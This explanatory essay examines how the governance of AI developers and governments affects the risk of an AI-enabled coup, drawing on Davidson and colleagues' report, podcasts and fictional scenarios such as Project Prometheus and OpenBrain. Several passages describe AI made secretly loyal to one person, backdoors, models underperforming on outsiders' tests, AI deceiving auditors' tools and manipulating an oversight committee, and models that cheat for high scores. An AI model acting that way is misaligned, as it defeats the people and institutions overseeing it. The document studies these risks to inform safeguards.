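# How the Governance of AI Companies and States Affects the Risk of an AI-Enabled Coup

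## What an AI-enabled coup is and how governance bears on it

An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power, by one person or a small group, that advanced AI makes possible. Plotters have always depended on soldiers, officials and engineers, but in this kind of coup AI systems do much of the work those people would have done. No such coup has taken place. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, April 2025), a report for the research institute Forethought, argued that one could happen even in an established democracy.

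Governance affects the risk of an AI-enabled coup because it determines who decides which instructions the most capable AI systems follow and who may inspect or use them. In a private frontier developer (an organisation that trains the most capable AI of its time), the chief executive, the board and some senior staff make these decisions, within any limits set by law. In a state project, ministers, generals or an appointed director make them. A would-be coup leader who can make all these decisions alone has few other people to persuade or evade.

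### What counts as a coup

In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2025), *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson distinguished two main types of coup. In a military coup, senior officers order units to occupy key buildings and announce over the radio that they have taken over. In an executive coup, or self-coup, a sitting head of state or government removes the checks on the office. AI adds a third type, the corporate coup, in which the people who run an AI developer take power. Davidson called this type more speculative because there is little precedent beyond the "banana republic" cases, in which a rich foreign company arranged a coup in a poor country.

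An executive coup usually grows out of backsliding, the gradual removal of checks by an elected leader who works largely within the political system. The line between the two is blurred. Davidson's best example was Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades and which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020, though it did not change on any single day. A workable test is whether any court, legislature or electorate can still overrule or remove the leader. As long as one can, the country has experienced backsliding but not a seizure of power. The test is easier to apply in hindsight than at the time, which is a problem for judges and legislators who are waiting for an unmistakable coup before they act.

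Lawful centralisation also differs from a coup because it concentrates power without anyone seizing it. For example, a legislature may vote to merge a country's AI developers into one project, but this may give somebody the means to seize power later. Davidson and colleagues also exclude the case of a company that outgrows the rest of the economy and buys most of a country's resources, perhaps without breaking a law. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, has a wider scope and counts power grabs as one route to concentrated power, alongside great wealth and the erosion of most people's ability to understand what is going on.

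In an AI-enabled coup, a human gives the orders and the AI carries them out, whereas in a takeover by misaligned AI, the systems pursue aims that no human chose. Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center, says of the takeover risk in Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, that training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that a swarm of such models might one day try to overthrow a government. Alignment in the narrow sense of getting AI to do what its controllers intend would not remove the risk of a coup, because a coup leader wants AI that obeys. A leader might also stage a coup with systems that only seem aligned, and Davidson and colleagues expect that such a coup could hold until the systems took power.

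Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, doubts that rogue AI could seize military power and thinks doing so would be much harder than many suggest. His doubts apply only partly to coups, because a president or a general starts with lawful authority over soldiers, budgets and procurement, which a rogue system lacks.

### Why coups have needed other people

A coup can have very few active participants. Davidson and colleagues cite sixty troops in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and ten soldiers in Ghana in 1981. The plotters needed everyone else not to intervene.

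Davidson explained the mechanism to AXRP using *Seizing Power*, a study of military coups by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Few soldiers want to fight their own countrymen, so each tries to end up on the winning side, and judges which side that is by what the others seem to be doing. Before a coup, everyone expects the army to back the government, which gives each soldier a reason to back it too. The plotters have to make soldiers expect the coup to succeed instead. They might capture the radio station and claim the support of the senior generals, or gather the top officers in a room and announce that everyone present has agreed. Both tactics rely on nobody contradicting the plotters. A tenth of the army can win this way even if most of the rest would prefer the old government, provided the rest don't know that about one another. In mature democracies, soldiers expect their comrades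 to stay loyal to the constitution, which is a large part of why coups there almost never happen.

Holding power takes more people than seizing it. Davidson mentioned a military government in Ghana that handed power back because of widespread discontent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly argues that dictators need a coalition of supporters to administer the state and prevent uprisings. If AI that obeyed the dictator could run the state's key functions, and drones and robots could do the policing, the dictator would no longer need that coalition.

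A plotter would not need to automate the whole army to seize power. Davidson reckoned that it might be enough if 10 per cent of military AI systems were loyal to the plotter and the other 90 per cent defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis. AI could also replace officials who would balk at surveillance or at prosecuting opponents. Replacing engineers also matters, because secret weapons programmes have always needed staff who might talk. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, according to 80,000 Hours. After the coup, a general strike would do little harm to a ruler with an AI workforce, and the ruler could dispense even with the allies who had helped.

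*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), by contrast, argues that AI weakens authoritarian rulers, because their states depend on loyalty, sacrifice and honour, which machines can only simulate. It also argues that autonomous agents can be hacked and may themselves undermine the regime, and that automation leaves a growing number of citizens redundant and disaffected. The loyalty argument seems weak, since a coup leader needs obedience but not devotion. The hacking argument is stronger, but the same vulnerability that threatens an automated army's current commander may help someone else seize power. Davidson and colleagues list the hacking of military AI among their routes to a coup.

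### Singular loyalty: who sets the instructions

Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors, each of which depends on a decision by some person or body. One is singular loyalty, in which an AI system openly obeys one person or small group over the law and institutions. They expect pressure for military and government systems to follow the law, so they do not expect singular loyalty by default. But a head of state who commands the armed forces has a legitimate-sounding reason to demand obedience from military robots, and in a crisis few people may object. Current practice also leans toward obedience, since today's military AI only follows instructions and human operators are responsible for the legality of those instructions.

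In one of the report's scenarios, officials buy robot soldiers amid rising tension with a rival power. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict. As a result, the robots carry out illegal orders in some circumstances, even though no one intended to build them for a coup.

Whoever writes the system's instructions, whether in a procurement contract, a statute or a model spec (the document in which a developer states how its AI is meant to behave), therefore decides whether to permit or block singular loyalty. A rule that puts law above any officeholder closes the gap in the scenario, so long as the officeholder cannot rewrite it alone. Somebody must also interpret the rule, and the report finds no fully satisfactory way to arrange this. Systems that follow the drafters' intentions give the drafters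 too much power. Systems that defer fully to an appointed committee would let the committee stage a coup. Systems that interpret the text for themselves may act on loopholes that a human soldier would never take seriously. The report's firmest advice is to test the systems and their rules in advance against a huge range of unusual cases.

### Secret loyalty: who may inspect

An AI system has a secret loyalty when it appears to serve others but is covertly committed to the interests of one person or group. Such a system works flexibly for its real principal, as a human spy would, whereas a backdoor may only trigger a few odd behaviours on rare inputs. As early evidence, Davidson and colleagues point to "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to hide their goals until they could act on them. They concede that the deception of the time was basic and easy to discover, so this evidence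 shows little more than that secret loyalty is possible in principle.

They worry more about automated research. A chief executive could tell the AI systems that do the company's research to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive. That generation would make its successors loyal too, until compromised systems reached the government and the army. *AI Integrity* (2026), a study of backdoors and secret loyalties, also lists foreign states and disgruntled insiders as possible culprits, but adds that executives at frontier developers may face "unprecedented temptation or pressure" during a sudden jump in capability.

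Whether such a plot succeeds depends on who may inspect the AI, with what access, and when. An army that audits a system on delivery may be years too late if the AI systems that designed it were already compromised. Auditors who may only question the finished model are worse placed than those who can read its training data and code, but a developer can refuse that access, citing security or trade secrecy. Inspectors may also have weaker AI than the developer they are inspecting. However, Davidson and colleagues think that anyone with access to the training data might easily spot the training needed to instil a secret loyalty.

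### Exclusive access: who may use the AI

Exclusive access means that a few people can use AI capabilities far stronger than anyone else's. It can arise between organisations as rising costs leave fewer of them able to compete, or as a government merges them into one. Automated research could widen the gap quickly. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that the first four months of it would bring about three years' worth of progress at recent rates, from software alone.

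It can also arise inside a single organisation. Today, many of a developer's staff need access to its best models because they do the research. Once AI does the research, fewer people need access, and an executive or a minister can ask for an unrestricted version of a model on grounds of productivity or national security. Few subordinates would be able to refuse.

The report's remedy is to decide in advance that the board, many employees, auditors, legislators from more than one party, and perhaps trusted foreign governments will get the same access as the people at the top. Where a capability is too dangerous to share, the report recommends at least letting them see the logs of how it is used. Sharing access has its own dangers, most plainly with hacking and weapons design, so this decision involves a trade-off, unlike a ban on secret loyalties.

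### How the factors feed one another

The factors reinforce one another. An executive whose AI staff openly obey only him can order them to plant secret loyalties, with no human engineer to object. Exclusive access to a superhuman adviser could help a president get obedient systems into the army and judge beforehand whether they would go along with a coup. Secret loyalty can also create exclusive access, because a system may work at full strength for its principal and underperform for everyone else, or give the principal's opponents bad advice.

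Davidson told AXRP that openly loyal military robots might be enough for a coup without any brilliant AI strategist, because the strategy would be obvious. He was much less sure that exclusive access would be enough by itself. It would most likely be used to get loyal systems into place, and a coup without them would rely on more exotic feats, such as rapidly building new weapons in automated factories.

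All of this assumes AI well beyond what existed in April 2025. Davidson and colleagues are considering systems that surpass top human experts in weapons development, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. To estimate scale, they start from a projection that the largest AI company might command about 10²³ computing operations per second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, so AI that matched the brain's efficiency would give that company the equivalent of between one million and ten billion human workers. The range is this wide mostly because the brain's computing power is so uncertain. Singular and secret loyalty also require that governments and armies deploy the systems. Automated AI research has come closer since April 2025, and Christiano expects much faster gains within a year or two as it begins, but building robots that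 can replace infantry is a separate engineering problem.

### Who could lead one

Davidson and colleagues name company executives, heads of state and military officials as the most likely leaders of an AI-enabled coup. Each starts with a different advantage. The executive controls how the AI is trained, the head of state can claim its obedience, and the officer may hold the clearance to use its most dangerous functions. The director of a state AI project could have both control over training and a government's backing. These people may also work together. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a pseudonymous forecast (nonplus, 2026), ranks a partnership between a democratic head of government and a leading AI company among the two largest routes. A leader does not have to want a coup from the start. Davidson and colleagues find it most plausible that the person first seeks something more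 modest, or comes to believe that holding back would be a catastrophe.

### Project Prometheus

The report's most detailed scenario involves a leader of that last sort. In 2030 the US government gathers all frontier AI development and computing power into a single body, Project Prometheus, and appoints Dr Nathan Reeves to run it with very broad authority. Once the project has an AI system that can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces the human researchers with systems that answer only to him. He comes to fear that Pentagon officials will weaponise the technology. An AI adviser that only he can use suggests making every future system secretly loyal to him. Outside testers don't detect this loyalty, because no outside organisation has AI as capable as the project's. The military then deploys the project's drones, tanks and communication networks. When the President tries to escalate a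 foreign conflict, Reeves sends combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

The government owns Project Prometheus throughout. The President keeps formal authority, the legal right to give orders to Reeves and the army, but Reeves has actual command because the machines obey only him. Public ownership determines who appoints the director, but not who can change the systems' instructions, who is equipped to inspect the systems or who can use the adviser. In the story, each of these is open only to Reeves or to no one. Centralisation makes inspection harder by removing the rival developers whose AI might have caught the backdoor. A state project that required a second signature on changes to training, or kept independent teams with equal access, would be just as public and much harder for one person to take over.

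80,000 Hours tells a companion story in which more people share control. In it, Project Fortress puts American AI under a council of officials and company executives. One company, Apex AI, holds only three of the nine seats, but it supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president proposes blocking Apex's merger with a competitor, the council's models forecast economic collapse and the proposal is quietly dropped. By 2035 the executives could seize the council outright but see no need to. This is a borderline case of a coup, because control has passed to people whom the rest of the council could formally outvote, and nobody has visibly seized power. Both stories are fictional, and they show how an arrangement could fail but not how likely it is to fail.

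## How probability estimates depend on governance

Few people have published a probability for an AI-enabled coup, and the estimates that exist are informal guesses. They are still worth examining because each depends on assumptions about governance, such as whether anyone will regulate AI companies in time and whether Congress and the courts will restrain a president.

### Davidson's 10 per cent

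In August 2025 Davidson told AXRP that he put the risk for the United States at about 10 per cent, a figure he called "very made up". It was close to his figure for a takeover by misaligned AI.

He reached this estimate by separating the steps he thinks likely from those he doubts. He thinks it likely that very few companies will develop superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The government could then take a great deal of control over that AI. If it doesn't try, power will stay with companies whose chief executives face few effective checks. He also expects those executives to use AI to increase their own influence, at least a little. He is less sure that one of them would do something egregious, such as giving the AI a secret loyalty, or that the plot would work. He supposed there might be two such doubtful steps, each with a probability of about 40 per cent.

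Two doubtful steps at 40 per cent each multiply to 16 per cent. For the overall estimate to be 10 per cent, the likely steps would need a joint probability of about 63 per cent, though Davidson didn't state this number. Small changes to the doubtful steps matter a lot, since together they give 9 per cent if each is 30 per cent likely and 25 per cent if each is 50 per cent likely. Davidson also wondered whether the overall estimate should be higher, because a coup could come from a company or from the executive branch and perhaps the two risks should be added. If each route had a 10 per cent chance and they were independent, the total would be 19 per cent.

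Davidson's 10 per cent estimate already includes a forecast about governance. One of his reasons for doubting that an executive would instil a secret loyalty is that, by the time this is possible, the world may have noticed the danger and introduced checks. The risk in a country that takes no precautions would therefore be higher than 10 per cent. Nor can a legislator work out the benefit of a new law by simply subtracting its effect from 10 per cent, because Davidson may already have expected such a law.

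Davidson gave the same number in an interview for the Future of Life Institute's podcast, which The Cognitive Revolution rebroadcast as *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. Asked about the next 30 years, he put the risk at about 10 per cent for the United States and said that existing political trends without AI would give around 2 per cent. He attributed much of the difference to the prospect of fast AI progress under weak constraints, with companies facing almost no regulation and a president successfully expanding the powers of the office. The 10 per cent figure is best read as the same guess with a deadline added, not as a second piece of evidence.

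When the host asked about the next five years, Davidson gave no number. He said he would see no risk in that period if AI could not speed up AI research. If it can, he said he couldn't rule out that AI automates the research within three years, a few people control superintelligent AI a year later, and they seize power a year after that.

The 30-year figure also doesn't show when the danger would come. Davidson expects the risk to rise as governments and armies hand work over to AI, and then possibly to fall well below today's level if the AI systems follow the law and report suspicious orders. He said on The Cognitive Revolution that the whole episode could begin and end within one four-year presidential term, so voters would have no chance to intervene. On this view, the rules in force during the handover matter far more than the average quality of government over the three decades.

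### Other estimates

The other published estimate specific to this danger comes from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenarios. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025) reports that the team's guesses for the probability of a chief executive using AI to become dictator range from 2 to 20 per cent, a tenfold difference among colleagues who had worked through the same scenarios.

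This figure differs from Davidson's in what it measures. It covers only a single company leader, and including presidents, generals or groups would raise it. It also has no deadline and assumes that AI doesn't take over by itself. Multiplying the figure by the probability that AI doesn't take over removes that assumption. The range becomes 1.8 to 18 per cent with Davidson's 10 per cent chance of AI takeover, and 1 to 10 per cent with a 50 per cent chance.

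Kastner thinks a takeover by a chief executive is less likely if alignment proves so difficult that the government has to coordinate a slowdown, because officials would then be watching what happens inside AI companies.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* thought that Kastner's scenario overrates what AI can do against existing political institutions. The commenter doubted that subtle manipulation, for instance of social media algorithms, could multiply a chief executive's odds of becoming dictator by more than ten. A tenfold increase in the odds would raise a chance of one in a thousand to about 1 per cent, or a chance of one in a hundred to about 9 per cent. The commenter had low confidence in this view, which covers only manipulation. Backdoors in an army's weapons, which the scenario also includes, could matter much more.

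In November 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Which of these nations will experience a successful coup d'etat before 2040?* gave the United States a 2 per cent chance. The question covers coups of every kind and doesn't mention AI. As a rough comparison, spreading Davidson's 10 per cent evenly over 30 years would give about 5 per cent before 2040, more than twice the Metaculus forecast, although he doesn't expect an even spread.

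The definition of a coup may explain some of the gap. The same forecasters gave China 1 per cent and Russia 25 per cent, whereas Davidson told AXRP that both countries face a very large risk of an executive coup because their leaders have already completed at least half the steps. He added that people in China might see such a coup as cementing the existing system. If a leader gradually makes himself impossible to remove, that may never count as a coup d'état under the terms of a forecasting question.

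Surveys of experts add little. In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, ac and jonasschuett (2021) collected answers from 75 AI safety and governance researchers about which existential risks from AI they found most likely. They did so in August 2020, nearly five years before Davidson and colleagues set out the case that AI could enable coups. There seems to be no survey or well-known forecasting question on AI-enabled coups, so nobody can compare Davidson's guess with a considered view from a larger group.

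### Four places where governance enters

For a coup to succeed, someone must gain the means, meaning command of AI capable of carrying it out. That person must then try. The attempt succeeds if nobody notices in time, or if those who notice can't stop it. If attempts fail only because other people stop them, the probability for any one route is:

chance of gaining the means × chance of trying × (1 − chance that others notice in time × chance that they can then stop it)

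The numbers in this table are invented. They show how the formula works and estimate nothing.

| | Corporate coup | Executive coup |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains the means | 25% | 25% |
| That person tries | 25% | 30% |
| Others notice in time | 40% | 80% |
| Those who notice can stop it | 50% | 25% |
| **Probability of a coup** | **5%** | **6%** |

An attempt has a 20 per cent chance of failing in both columns, but for different reasons. The corporate plot is hard to notice but fairly easy to stop once noticed. The executive plot happens mostly in the open, but its leader commands many of the people who might stop it.

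The same reform can therefore have very different effects on the two routes. If better audits doubled the chance of noticing a corporate plot, from 40 to 80 per cent, the risk of a corporate coup would fall from 5 to 3.75 per cent. Perfect detection of an executive plot would lower the risk of an executive coup only from 6 to about 5.6 per cent, because most of those who noticed would still be powerless to stop it. Doubling the chance of stopping the president once the plot is noticed, from 25 to 50 per cent, would lower that risk to 4.5 per cent.

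Governance affects the means for a coup by determining who can command the strongest AI and how far it surpasses everyone else's. In a Future of Life Institute interview that The Cognitive Revolution rebroadcast, Davidson suggested watching the gap between the leading developers, the share of government and military work that AI does, and whether Congress and the courts can see how companies and the executive branch use dangerous capabilities. All of these can change even if nobody intends a coup.

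Rules can influence the chance that someone attempts a coup, though that chance seems to depend more on character. Davidson argues that ordinary safeguards might keep a chief executive from seeing a path to a coup. If the company never gives the executive an unrestricted version of its AI, he has no AI adviser to point one out. Kastner notes that an executive also can't easily tell AI that is secretly loyal to him from AI that is using him and will turn on him later. An executive who takes that danger seriously has a reason to hold back.

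Noticing a plot and stopping it are separate problems. In Kastner's scenario, the heads of rival companies suspect the chief executive of the leading company, OpenBrain, and get permission to test its AI for hidden loyalties. By then the AI can deceive their tools, and officials attribute the rivals' remaining complaints to envy. An earlier audit might have detected the hidden loyalties, and a body with the authority to suspend the AI on suspicion alone might have stopped the plot.

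### A worked example: nationalisation

The table's invented figures are 5 per cent for a corporate coup and 6 per cent for an executive coup. If we assume for now that the two routes are independent, the chance that neither happens is 0.95 × 0.94, or 89.3 per cent, so the chance of at least one coup is 10.7 per cent.

Now suppose that the government nationalises the leading developer and that this cuts the corporate risk to 1 per cent. If the executive risk stayed at 6 per cent, the total would fall to 6.9. But the executive branch now commands the AI, so its risk probably rises. At 8 per cent the total is 8.9, which is still an improvement. At 12 per cent it is 12.9, which is worse than before. The break-even point is about 9.8 per cent:

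1 − 0.99 × (1 − 0.098) ≈ 10.7%

In the table, the president starts with a 25 per cent chance of gaining the means. Nationalisation raises the total if it pushes that chance above about 41 per cent and the table's other figures for the executive stay the same. Keeping the chance below that threshold would be hard, since much of the purpose of nationalisation is to give the executive branch the strongest AI. A statute accompanying the transfer could offset the effect, for example by requiring the AI to refuse unlawful orders or by giving Congress its own inspectors. Davidson thinks that a carefully designed central project could carry less risk than the present arrangement, although he would prefer several regulated projects.

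The example omits the director a state project would need. Davidson and colleagues count such project leaders among the most likely plotters, as in their story of Project Prometheus. Suppose that the executive risk rises only to 8 per cent and that the director adds 2 per cent. The total is again 10.7 per cent (1 − 0.99 × 0.92 × 0.98), so the director's added risk cancels the whole gain. If the government appoints the company's old chief executive as director, with the same staff and access, even the fall from 5 to 1 per cent may reflect only a change of job title.

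### Why the routes are not independent

Multiplying the two probabilities assumes that the two kinds of coup are independent. They probably are not, because sudden AI progress, hidden loyalties that are hard to detect, and rapid automation of the army would each make both easier. When two dangers tend to arise in the same circumstances, the chance of at least one is lower than the independent calculation suggests. With figures of 5 and 6 per cent, that chance could be as low as 6 per cent, if a corporate coup would happen only in circumstances where an executive coup would also happen, or as high as 11 per cent, if the two never coincided.

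That range is narrow, and correcting for correlation would not change many decisions. A more serious difficulty is that companies and governments react to each other, so a policy aimed at one changes the probabilities for both. In Kastner's scenario, this happens before any nationalisation. In July 2027 OpenBrain's chief executive expects the government to realise how important AI is. He fears that it will nationalise the company or regulate it out of existence, and decides to act while he can. In the table's terms, the threat of nationalisation raises the chance that he attempts a coup. If that chance rose from 25 to 40 per cent, the corporate risk would rise from 5 to 8 per cent and the total from 10.7 to 13.5 per cent. The later transfer couldn't reduce the corporate risk to 1 per cent if the AI was already loyal to him.

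In the story, the president then sets up an oversight committee of officials and company representatives. It removes the chief executive's special access and puts company decisions to a vote, changes that would normally look like progress. But the AI that advises the committee already serves the chief executive. It persuades the other members not to seize power for themselves, and helps convince the government to merge the country's computing power into one project. As a result, rival developers who might have exposed him lose their independence. He becomes adviser to a new president and makes the real decisions. The story is fiction, written to show how a takeover might succeed, but it illustrates a point missing from the nationalisation example, that the effect of state control depends partly on whether it comes before or after someone has tampered with the AI.

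Some of the risk can't be assigned to the company or the state alone, because a company leader and a head of government may act together, as in the partnership that nonplus ranks so high. If the president supplies legal authority and the company supplies obedient AI, each removes an obstacle that would have stopped the other. Rules that rely on the two to check each other do little in that case, and an independent court or a rival developer matters more.

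### Moving risk between actors

In an 80,000 Hours interview that Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, worried that some measures against power grabs shift the likelihood from one actor to another, and that it isn't clear whether they reduce the overall risk. She said government oversight of AI companies may prevent corporate coups but make it easier for officials to abuse their position. Audits for secret loyalties may do the same, she added. A well-meaning company might secretly build in a way to switch off its AI if a government used it to seize power, and a thorough audit would remove that safeguard.

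On the invented numbers, the audit example looks weak. Better audits cut the corporate risk from 5 to 3.75 per cent, so the executive risk would have to rise from 6 to above about 7.2 per cent for the total to increase. If the audits changed nothing else, the chance that those who noticed would stop a president would have to fall from 25 per cent to below 5. Secret switches inside company software would then have to account for most of the country's ability to resist a presidential coup. That seems implausible for a country with working courts and a human army, though less so for one whose army consists largely of a single company's machines. Even there, the company could use a switch that only it knew about just as well for its own coup. An openly agreed power to suspend the system, divided among several bodies, would offer the same protection without the secrecy.

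Hadshar's point about government oversight is stronger, but "oversight" covers powers with very different effects. Letting officials read training records and interview staff makes them more likely to notice a corporate plot, while letting them direct the training gives them some of the means for a coup by the executive branch. On The Cognitive Revolution, Davidson similarly distinguished setting broad limits on what AI may do for anyone from making it loyal to the head of state. Limits that forbid everyone to use AI for a coup don't give the people who write them the means to stage one. So Hadshar's warning applies most strongly to nationalisation and informal state command, and much less to inspection by people who can't give the AI orders.

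Some measures could reduce both the corporate and the executive risk. Suppose a law required all military AI to refuse unlawful orders, whoever gave them, and this cut the chance of gaining the means from 25 to 15 per cent on each route. The corporate risk would then be 3 per cent, the executive risk 3.6 per cent and the total about 6.5 per cent. Hadshar leans towards measures that help against several dangers, especially tools that help courts, journalists and the public understand what is happening. She also warns that a tool for coordinating citizens may help plotters coordinate.

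A measure that only shifts risk between actors may still be worthwhile if some coups would do less harm than others. Davidson thinks that rule by ten people would be very bad but considerably better than rule by one, because a group contains more moral views and has to compromise. On that reasoning, shifting risk from a single director to a council would be an improvement even if the total stayed the same. Choosing between a company and a government is harder. When Qureshi asked which to trust if those were the only options, Hadshar said there was no robust answer. Some people would prefer Google as world dictator because they think it is more competent, while others would prefer the US government because it represents voters and faces stronger checks.

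## The case that company leaders are the main danger

Company leaders can use their company's strongest AI as soon as it works. Davidson told AXRP that they will have exclusive access by default, and that the executive branch would have to intervene substantially in AI development to get it. People who see a corporate coup as the main danger also argue that automation will remove the staff who could object, that outsiders may not notice, and that a large enough lead in AI could become industrial and then military power.

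### From early access to military power

Developers use new models internally for months before releasing them. Davidson and colleagues think this delay will matter far more once AI speeds up AI research, because a few months could then mean an enormous gap in capability. They also expect developers to withhold the most dangerous capabilities, such as weapons research and advanced hacking, from the public, which is sensible but leaves those capabilities with the company. Few companies are serious contenders for the lead in AI. By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of hard science questions. A company that got well ahead could extend its lead by buying up chips or lobbying for restrictions on its competitors.

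Many employees at AI companies now work with "helpful-only" models, which lack most of the safeguards in the public versions. Davidson and colleagues expect companies to restrict access to these models as they become more dangerous, but they doubt that the restrictions would constrain a chief executive. A chief executive could also direct more of the company's computing power to their own projects unless a board or an internal control stopped them.

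For now, a company's staff are a serious obstacle to a coup by its leaders. Davidson told AXRP that asking employees to keep quiet about a coup would backfire, because they are part of the wider society and would talk. This protection weakens as AI takes over the research. In one example from his report, a company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers. Some engineers want the system to respect ethical limits as well as legal ones, but management argues successfully that this would harm productivity. The finished system follows any legal instruction, which could include planting a secret loyalty in the next model, since doing so may not be illegal.

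It is unclear how soon this could happen. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) finds empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but is less certain how much this will accelerate AI capabilities. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports that Christiano saw a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nothing slows development. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen. His estimate covers only the AI's capability, not how likely a chief executive is to order it to overthrow the government.

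People outside the company might not know how capable its AI had become. In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues wrote that no rule required developers to disclose publicly what their internal models could do. An executive could also tell a model loyal to him to do badly on outsiders' tests. The first proposal from Fist and colleagues is to give the government and the public a better view of automated AI research, which suggests they think outsiders still see too little.

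The last step is turning a lead in AI into physical force. Until now, anyone raising a private army has needed many people and a long time, so the government could notice and stop it. Davidson and colleagues argue that one developer's AI could do more military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade, and that robots could do the manufacturing. In their example, a company automates its own work, raises trillions of dollars and builds a huge number of factories and robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive has the robots build an army of drones and declares himself acting head of state.

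This last step is the weakest part of the case. It requires robots far better than today's and a government that lets one company build a robot industry without keeping inspectors in the factories. A company whose AI designed the army's own weapons would need to build less itself. Davidson worries most about one developer's AI making all the military systems, because that developer would be a single point of failure for the whole army.

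### The OpenBrain scenario

In Kastner's scenario for the AI Futures Project, OpenBrain's chief executive founded the company with fairly attractive aims: curing cancer, fixing climate change and perhaps achieving immortality. By July 2027 OpenBrain has hundreds of thousands of AI coders better than any human, and he is frustrated with officials who still treat AI as a normal technology. He fears nationalisation, heavy regulation and that panicking officials will misuse the company's AI for their own political ends. He wants to keep the government out both because he wants a good future for humankind and because he likes being in control. In August, as calls for oversight grow, he has the company's AI made secretly loyal to him, but puts off deciding whether he will ever use that loyalty.

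In Kastner's scenario, OpenBrain has few checks on its chief executive. His AI assistant never refuses a request and keeps no record of their conversations. He lacks the skill to tamper with the models and wouldn't dare ask an engineer to do it, but he doesn't need one because AI already does most of the research. The company's monitoring is designed mainly to catch spies and hackers, and secondarily misbehaving AI, but not the chief executive. When he needs access that he doesn't have, a few submissive employees give it to him, and no rule requires a second person to approve. Security never became a priority at OpenBrain because people feared it would slow progress.

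For this story, Kastner assumes that one company has a commanding lead and a power-hungry chief executive. He also assumes that developers can give AI the goals they want, but that nobody can confidently check which goals an AI has. He admits that the last two assumptions are in tension, since it is hard to see how developers could instil goals reliably without being able to check them. In a note on a cross-posted copy, he calls the scenario one plausible story among a few that seem roughly equally likely to him.

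Some founders of real AI companies had the same fear. Kastner quotes an email that came out in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. In it, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that the organisation's goal was partly "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can do. Sutskever warned the recipient against creating a structure that would let the recipient become a dictator if he chose to. The email shows that people in a position to build such a structure took the possibility seriously, though it doesn't show that a coup is likely.

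### Arms makers and fruit companies

Arms makers have long supplied armies with weapons that could overthrow a government. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked Davidson whether any arms maker had ever used its weapons to stage a coup, and Davidson knew of no case. He gave two reasons. The weapons need soldiers to operate them, and the military trains those soldiers, who are committed to the rule of law. An army also buys from many suppliers, so the companies would have to conspire.

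Davidson thinks AI could remove both obstacles. A company that makes autonomous weapons supplies a force that can fight without soldiers, and the market for frontier AI may shrink to between one and three companies. The argument is reasonable but depends on changes that haven't happened yet. As long as people operate most weapons, or several rival developers supply the army, an AI company is in much the same position as an arms maker.

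Companies have occasionally brought about coups, most famously the fruit company in the "banana republic" case. These cases show that some companies will help overthrow a government when doing so is profitable and easy. But they provide little evidence about whether a company could overthrow the government of a rich country, because the fruit company still relied on soldiers and faced a much weaker state than the United States.

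Filan also asked about mercenaries, who, unlike arms makers, have fighters. Davidson couldn't think of a case of mercenaries taking over the state that hired them. The closest example was Yevgeny Prigozhin, the Russian mercenary leader who marched towards Moscow and then gave up.

### The risk of discovery

A president can demand obedient AI openly, but a chief executive has to hide what he is doing. Davidson raised this objection himself and largely accepted it. If a company trained a secretly loyal model and a copy survived, someone might expose it five years later with a test nobody had thought of during training. Records of the training data might also survive, and some employees would have tools for examining the model. Davidson thinks today's models are too unreliable for anyone to do this undetected. Even during most of a period of very rapid AI progress, an executive might conclude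 that he would probably get caught.

His only reply was that really superintelligent AI could probably find a way at some point. Discovering the loyalty also doesn't help if the coup has already happened. In Kastner's scenario, the executive plants the loyalty in August 2027, and by late 2028 his AI is spreading through the government and the military. A test invented five years after he planted it would not arrive until 2032. But if an executive waits, the evidence remains, and the chance that someone will find it grows every year. The prospect of better tests should therefore deter a cautious executive more than one who plans to move quickly.

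### The variety of military systems

Even if nobody discovers the loyalty, it still has to be passed on to the AI systems that control the weapons. Davidson expects hundreds of specialised systems to run hundreds of kinds of equipment, rather than one general-purpose model controlling every drone and robot. The company's AI would have to help design all these systems so that one person could ultimately control them, while contractors reviewed the designs and the armed forces looked for Chinese sabotage. Davidson said this might be impossible, which he counted as a reason for hope.

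Davidson and colleagues give a partial answer. If one developer's AI is much better than anyone else's, the army may use it to develop most of its systems, and no other organisation may have the expertise to check them. The plotter also needs only part of the army, provided the rest doesn't intervene. Both points are sound, but the first applies only if one developer has a large lead. With two developers of similar strength, each could examine the other's work. So the variety of military systems protects a country well when developers compete, but much less if they don't.

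### Trusting the AI with a coup

Filan, like Kastner, thought that a chief executive should be afraid to attempt a coup, because he can't be certain whom the AI serves. Even if he is 95 per cent sure that it serves him, there is a one in 20 chance that his coup will hand power to the AI, and people who run AI companies already seem to have comfortable lives.

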